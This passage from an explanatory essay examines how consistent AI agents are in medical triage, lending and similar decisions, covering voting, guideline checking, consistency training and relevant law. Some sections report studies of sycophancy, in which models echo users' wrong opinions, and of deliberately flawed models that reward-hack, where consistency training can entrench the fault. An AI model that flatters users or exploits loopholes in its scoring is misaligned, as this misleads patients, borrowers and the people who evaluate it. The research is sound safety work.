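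Dropping a model after seeing the results is a good reason for suspicion, but luck is a poor explanation for the matching rankings of the other five. Three random rankings of five models have a 1 in 14,400 chance of being identical. Even if the researchers could have dropped any one of the six models to get a match, the chance would have been at most 1 in 2,400.

The exclusion matters more for what a buyer can conclude. One of the six models reversed its position completely, and a company planning to use it for drones could not have predicted this from its triage or investment results. Hospitals and banks have less reason to worry because all six models, including Grok 4, have the same order in triage and investment.

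The drone task is also the weakest of the three. In it, Sun and colleagues measure caution by how often the player moves up or down instead of forward while the wind is blowing. But the wind pushes the drone forward or back, so moving up or down doesn't correct for it, though it may avoid a wall. The player also rates the danger after the flight, so the rating can't have influenced its decisions. A reckless player that hits several walls may even rate the route as more dangerous as a result. Grok 4's reversal may therefore be due as much to the drone measure as to the model.

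The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than the people's, which Sun and colleagues attribute to training that pulls models towards an average. Some of the difference is due to sample size. If attitudes followed a bell curve, six people picked at random would typically cover only about half the range that 100 people would. Each person also had at most 15 minutes per task, which may have added noise to the human results and made people look more varied than they are.

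The stable order could also come from how models use the rating scale. Suppose two models assign the same urgency level to every patient, but one rates a typical case at 60 and the other at 40. The first will look bolder because it seems to accept more risk before it acts. A habit of giving high ratings could easily carry over from patients to markets, which would produce a stable ranking even if the models behaved the same way. Every model faced the same conditions in the repeated runs, so comparing their ratings there would show directly whether the models that rank as bold simply give higher ratings.

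## What makes decisions more consistent, and at what cost?

Developers can make an agent more consistent by controlling its computation, combining several runs, moving part of the decision out of the model, or training the model to treat equivalent questions alike. All four have raised agreement in experiments, but few involved real medical or financial decisions. None guarantees better decisions, and some can make a model's mistakes harder to notice.

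### Controlling the computation

A hospital that runs its own model can set the temperature to zero, use software that adds numbers in the same order however many people are using the server, and keep the same version of the model indefinitely. Together these steps remove most of the variation between identical runs. A hospital that uses a provider's model may have none of these options, because the provider chooses the software, retires old versions and sometimes fixes the temperature.

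A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models at temperature zero gave different answers to equivalent prompts. It adds that giving a model the same documents to consult does not guarantee consistent answers either.

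Setting the temperature to zero can increase the effect of wording. Suppose Mrs. Lind's agent gives "restart" a 51 percent chance under one wording and a 49 percent chance under another. At a temperature of 1, the wording hardly matters, because about half the patients are told "restart" either way. At zero, every patient who uses the first wording is told "restart" and every patient who uses the second is told "wait".

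Keeping an old version of a model can also leave its advice out of date. If doctors change their guidelines on blood thinners, a model from before the change will keep giving the old advice until someone adds the new guideline to its prompt or replaces the model.

### Taking a vote

Suppose Mrs. Lind's agent recommends restarting apixaban in a share p of its runs. If the hospital runs the agent n times, where n is odd, and follows the majority, the chance that it tells her to restart is

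Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j),

where the sum runs over every j greater than n/2. With p at 80 percent and five runs, the agent recommends restarting five times with a probability of 33 percent, four times with 41 percent and exactly three times with 20 percent. These add up to 94 percent. Two patients with identical records would get different advice 32 percent of the time from single runs, but only 11 percent of the time from votes of five.

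If an AI agent choosing between two options for a patient picks each one in 50 percent of runs, taking a majority vote across runs doesn't make its decision more consistent. If it picks one option in 55 percent of runs, a hospital would need about 270 runs per patient before the majority favored that option 95 percent of the time.

The hospital can instead treat disagreement between runs as a warning and refer the case to a doctor. It could act on the agent's advice only if at least four of the five runs agree, or only if all five do. The table shows what would happen to patients, depending on how likely the agent is to give its more common answer for them.

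| Chance of the more common answer | Two single runs disagree | Two votes of five disagree | Referred unless four agree | Referred unless all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4% | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% | 26% | 67% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 58% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 94% |

The stricter rule refers nearly all of the close calls to a doctor, but it also refers two-thirds of the cases in which the agent leans fairly clearly one way. The looser rule saves the doctor time, but when the agent is equally likely to give either answer, 37.5 percent of patients still get advice without a referral. Half of those patients are told the opposite of what the other half are told.

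Neither rule catches an error that a model makes on every run, as when three models consistently underestimated the carbohydrates in the cheese sandwich. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* that methods which judge confidence by repeated sampling can be overconfident for this reason.

### When agents discuss their answers

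Some developers have several agents discuss a question before settling on an answer. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of discussion with simple averaging. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the roles of intake, provider and scheduler in an outpatient clinic. Each agent rated from 1 to 9 how much patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime should each count in planning appointments.

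The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's scores, and in another they also exchanged arguments. For comparison, a fixed formula moved every score 35 percent of the way towards the group's average in each round, without using the model again.

Before any discussion, the agents responded sensibly to the clinic's circumstances. When the description projected more overtime, they rated overtime 2.5 points higher on average. That difference fell to 1.0 points after they exchanged scores and 1.3 after they exchanged arguments. Their response to longer waiting times fell from 0.59 points to 0.29 and 0.19, respectively.

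Discussion also weakened the agents' roles. Before discussion, each agent gave its own main concern more weight than the other two agents did, in all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition. After the agents exchanged scores, this still clearly held in three combinations and was clearly reversed in six. When the exchange included arguments, it held in only one and was reversed in three. Discussion did not reliably produce agreement either. When projected overtime was high, the agents' weights ended up about twice as far apart as they had started.

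The averaging formula preserved all 12 role differences and cut the disagreement to about 27 percent of its original size (0.65³). This was almost inevitable, because moving every score towards the average keeps the scores in the same order. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against discussion than for averaging. It also used only one small model and ten invented clinic descriptions, and larger models might keep to their roles better.

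### Calculating the choice outside the model

A hospital can ask an agent for the inputs to a decision and leave the choice to an ordinary program. In Mrs. Lind's case, the agent would estimate her risk of another bleed, she would say how much worse a stroke would be than a bleed, and the program would compare the risk with the 5 percent threshold set by her answer. The recommendation then always follows from the reported risk.

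This also prevents circular rankings, because the program gives each possible date a single figure for expected harm and ranks the dates by it. Adding another date doesn't change the figures for the others.

The guarantee covers only the numbers the program receives. If the agent estimates a risk of 4 percent in one session and 6 percent in the next, the recommendation still flips. If the agent estimates the risks again for every pair of dates, circular choices can also return.

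Values are even harder to obtain from a model than risks. In a second experiment, Boresta and colleagues asked agents to choose between pairs of plans for an emergency department, hoping to infer how much each agent valued shorter waits. Each plan gave an average waiting time and the number of hours a minor injuries unit would open each week. But the choices depended largely on which plan came first, and only two of six combinations of model and role showed evidence that the plans' outcomes helped to predict the choices. A program that took its values from such choices would rank the plans perfectly consistently, but the ranking would partly reflect the order in which the plans were presented to the agents.

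Uncertainty about values can also change the final choice. In the appointment study, the program used one set of average weights and chose a schedule with 50 minutes of waiting, 15 minutes of idle time and 6 minutes of overtime. When it instead guarded against the worst case over a range of plausible weights, it chose a schedule with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. The two methods chose different schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons, and different emergency plans in 5 of 6. A manager who saw only the first schedule would not know that it depended on weights the agents had not agreed on.

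The way the program combines the values can also exclude reasonable options. None of the 11 emergency plans was better than another on both waiting time and opening hours, so a manager could sensibly pick any of them. Yet four of the plans can never come out best when a program adds up the two measures with fixed weights.

A program may also have less information than the model. Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions often contained information about a diagnosis that was missing from their reported probabilities. A hospital that acts only on the reported probability can explain its decisions but loses that information.

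### Checking each step against guidelines

Zhang and colleagues built a system called GLEAN to check the work of a diagnostic agent. The agent reads a patient's history, chooses examinations and tests, and names a disease. GLEAN finds clinical guidelines for that disease and asks a second model whether each of the agent's steps fits them. If the second model gives "yes" a probability s, the step contributes

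log(s / (1 − s))

to a running total, in which earlier steps count for less. A rating of 0.9 contributes 2.2, a rating of 0.5 contributes nothing, and a rating of 0.1 contributes −2.2. A statistical model, which the researchers fit to cases with known answers, turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right. If that probability is too uncertain, GLEAN consults more guidelines and considers rival diagnoses.

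The researchers tested GLEAN on three diseases, using cases from hospital records. Given one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, it rated the correct one higher more than 94 percent of the time. When the agent made several attempts at each case and GLEAN picked the best one, accuracy rose from 55.6 to 77.5 percent. In an early test without a guideline, the second model's ratings did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

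This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most other remedies because the agent worked through several steps and the cases had correct answers. Unlike a vote, checking against a guideline can also reveal an error that the agent makes every time. But GLEAN needs a guideline that covers the case, and Landon and colleagues chose the case that Mrs. Lind's is based on because guidelines give limited direction on it. The second model can also misread a guideline, and may do so consistently.

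### Showing a model its earlier answer

Lee and Park tried to make models more consistent by changing only the prompt. Before choosing an action, a model had to sort its information into facts, inferences and emotions, where "emotions" included anything that showed what mattered to the people involved. They tested this on eight Korean-language dilemmas from student life, none of which had a correct answer.

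Sorting the information raised the similarity of repeated answers in the 12 newer models by about 0.02, from about 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1. Some of the apparent benefit of a fixed answer format came from the way similarity was measured, because the software gives higher scores to answers that share a template. When Lee and Park removed the template's labels from the comparison, sorting still had a significant effect but the format alone did not.

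Showing a model its own first answer before asking again had a much larger effect, reducing the share of decisions that changed from 38.5 to 6.9 percent. The models had sorted their information in both conditions, so the drop came from seeing the earlier answer. Six of the 12 models never changed their decisions. Older models were less predictable, and one changed about 85 percent of its decisions even though it could see its first answer.

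Lee and Park left a thirteenth newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, out of these figures. OpenAI was retiring it, but it was also the only newer model that changed its decisions more often when shown its earlier answer. Lee and Park disclose this and report that including the model does not reverse any main finding. They also disclose pending patent applications on parts of the method.

Giving an agent its earlier advice would help Mrs. Lind in the same way as a doctor's notes, but it would also make later advice depend on the first answer. If the agent recommends restarting in 60 percent of first sessions and always repeats its first answer, it will tell the other 40 percent of patients in her position to wait, however often they ask. Two patients with the same record can still get opposite advice, even though each gets the same advice every time. The dilemmas also stayed the same between the two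 answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would change its advice if new test results came in.

### Training on equivalent questions

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so a model can do well on two questions without anyone checking whether its answers fit together. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for scoring related answers as a group. In one version of their proposal, training maximises

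L + λC,

where L is the usual score, C measures how consistent the answers to related questions are, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The usual score has to stay in the formula because a model could satisfy C alone by being so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, developed a method of this kind that does not need correct answers:

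1. Ask the model the same question in several wordings.
2. If more than half of the wordings lead to the same answer, treat that answer as correct. Otherwise, skip the question.
3. Train the model to give the majority answer under every wording, and move its less confident responses towards its more confident ones.

In tests on 11 sets of language questions, the method raised the chance that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave the same answer to two wordings of a question from 67 to 78 percent on average. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9 points. A small Llama model improved by similar amounts. Training on the majority answer alone raised agreement just as much, so the extra alignment in the third step added little to consistency.

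The method assumes that the majority is usually right. On three of the 11 sets it often wasn't, and the first model became more consistent on those sets without becoming clearly more accurate. On one of them, WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0 to 87.0 percent but the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0. These changes are small, but they show that training can raise agreement while making answers worse.

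The benefits extended beyond the training questions. When the researchers trained Qwen on one set of questions and tested it on another, agreement improved in 64 of 80 combinations. However, both models in the study had only about 3 billion parameters, and every question came with a fixed set of possible answers. The study did not test requests for advice or tasks with several steps.

Other researchers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for giving answers that agree across different wordings of a question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies this to systems that look up documents before they answer. It reports more consistent answers than the comparison methods, with no loss of quality. The researchers also checked accuracy on the original questions, because a model could otherwise get the reward by giving vague answers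 that fit any wording.

Training has a practical advantage over voting because a developer does it once, while voting requires extra queries for every question. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compares training with averaging in models that score how well a recorded sequence of actions carries out an instruction. Averaging the scores over five rewordings of an instruction reduced contradictions but did not eliminate them. Training the model to give equivalent instructions similar scores improved both consistency and accuracy without extra queries.

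### Training a model to ignore the user

Models often agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong, which is called sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat this as a failure of consistency. They record a model's answer to a plain question, then add a remark such as "I like answer A" and train the model to give the same answer as before. A second method trains the model to keep its internal activity, rather than its words, the same.

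Both methods reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount, and the first did so without lowering scores on general-knowledge questions. However, this training teaches the model to repeat whatever answer it gave without the remark. If that answer was wrong, the model learns to give it more firmly.

The developer must also decide what the model should ignore. A user's guess about a sum doesn't change the right answer. But if Mrs. Lind says she would rather wait because she dreads another bleed, she is telling the agent how she weighs the two risks. A model that had learned too broadly to ignore what users want might ignore her preference too.

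Consistency training can also strengthen a bad habit. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) created 108 deliberately flawed models at the UK AI Security Institute and tested seven kinds of consistency training on them. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in its scoring. The two most effective methods did so in 80 percent of runs. But sycophancy usually got worse, falling in only 12 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the method. These percentages show how often each fault became less common but don't measure the size of the change.

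Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training tends to remove intermittent faults and reinforce stable ones. Some methods generate several answers, pick the one with the highest score and train the model on it. Africa and Mani prove that picking answers this way makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with a user in 60 percent of its answers, and answers are scored by the model's confidence, which is always higher when it agrees. The highest-scoring of three answers will be a wrong agreement unless all three disagree, so the fault appears in 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, of the answers the model is trained on.

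In the experiments, selecting answers explained only part of the effect. Training a model on its own answers without selecting among them produced much of the drop in less stable faults.

The seven methods included both that Irpan and colleagues had used successfully against sycophancy. The results may differ because the models did. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, which usually had a reasonable answer to copy once the user's opinion was removed, while Africa and Mani had trained theirs to confirm users' answers. A developer can't assume that a method that helped one model will help another.

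A bank would probably have the same problem with the racial gap that Bowen and colleagues found in mortgage advice. Training that rewards agreement between wordings doesn't penalize a gap that appears under every wording. The bank would have to include pairs of applications that differ only in race, and then check whether the model had settled on the fairer decision or started refusing both applicants.

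### Who bears the cost?

Voting can reduce the total number of errors while making them more common for some patients. Suppose an agent gives the right advice in 80 percent of runs for 700 patients, but in only 30 percent of runs for 300 others, perhaps because they have a rarer condition. With one run each, the agent makes about 350 errors, 210 of them among the 300. If it instead gives each patient the majority answer from five runs, the total falls to about 292, but errors among the 300 rise to about 251. Those patients would also be less likely to get a different answer if they asked again, so they would have less reason to suspect a mistake.

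A majority vote also hides how much the runs disagreed. Mrs. Lind hears "restart" whether the runs split five to nothing or three to two. The hospital has already paid for the five runs, so it could easily tell her doctor how they split. The doctor should still not read a unanimous vote as proof that the answer is right, since it shows only how consistently the agent gives that answer.

The least-studied drawback of consistency is that a more consistent agent may respond less to facts that should change its decision. During their discussions, the clinic agents became much less responsive to overtime and waiting, but that experiment did not involve training. Pres and colleagues say it is still unclear when consistency training makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid.

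Testers can look for this problem by pairing each record with two others, one that should get the same advice and one that should not. For Mrs. Lind, the first might reword her notes and the second might lower her blood count. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training reduces how often an agent changes its advice from 20 to 5 percent for the equivalent records and from 90 to 60 percent for the different ones. A consistency score based only on the equivalent records would improve, but the agent would miss 40 percent of the changes that matter, up from 10 percent.

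### What the law requires

Laws on medical and lending systems generally require reliability without specifying how often two runs on the same case may differ. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that judge whether a person is creditworthy, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. The wording seems to concern steady performance more than identical answers. An agent that makes the right decision in 80 percent of cases every month might satisfy it even if its errors affect different applicants each time, although the article also requires resilience against inconsistencies.

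An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review (July 2026).

US bank supervisors have relied more on guidance. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency advised banks to have independent staff validate their models, to monitor the models in use and to compare predictions with outcomes. A bank that followed this advice with a lending agent would have good reason to repeat its tests whenever the provider changed the model. Supervisors can revise guidance more easily than legislators can change laws, so a bank also has to check whether the current version covers language models.

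In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused borrowers a firmer right. A lender must give them the specific reasons for the refusal or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. An inconsistent agent makes this hard to do honestly. It might cite an applicant's debts when it refuses him in six runs out of ten, but approve him with the same debts in the other four. Taking a vote across several runs doesn't solve this, because three runs may refuse him for three different reasons. Calculating the decision outside the model helps only partly. The bank can say that his estimated risk of default was 20 percent and its limit was 13 percent, but it still has to explain what in his file led to that estimate.

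US law exempts some programs that support doctors from regulation as medical devices, if the doctor can independently review the basis for their recommendations. An agent that advises Mrs. Lind directly would not qualify. The maker of a regulated device also generally needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has already approved a plan for them. So a company that builds a device on another firm's model needs to know when that model will change, and needs a plan for when the provider retires the version it tested.
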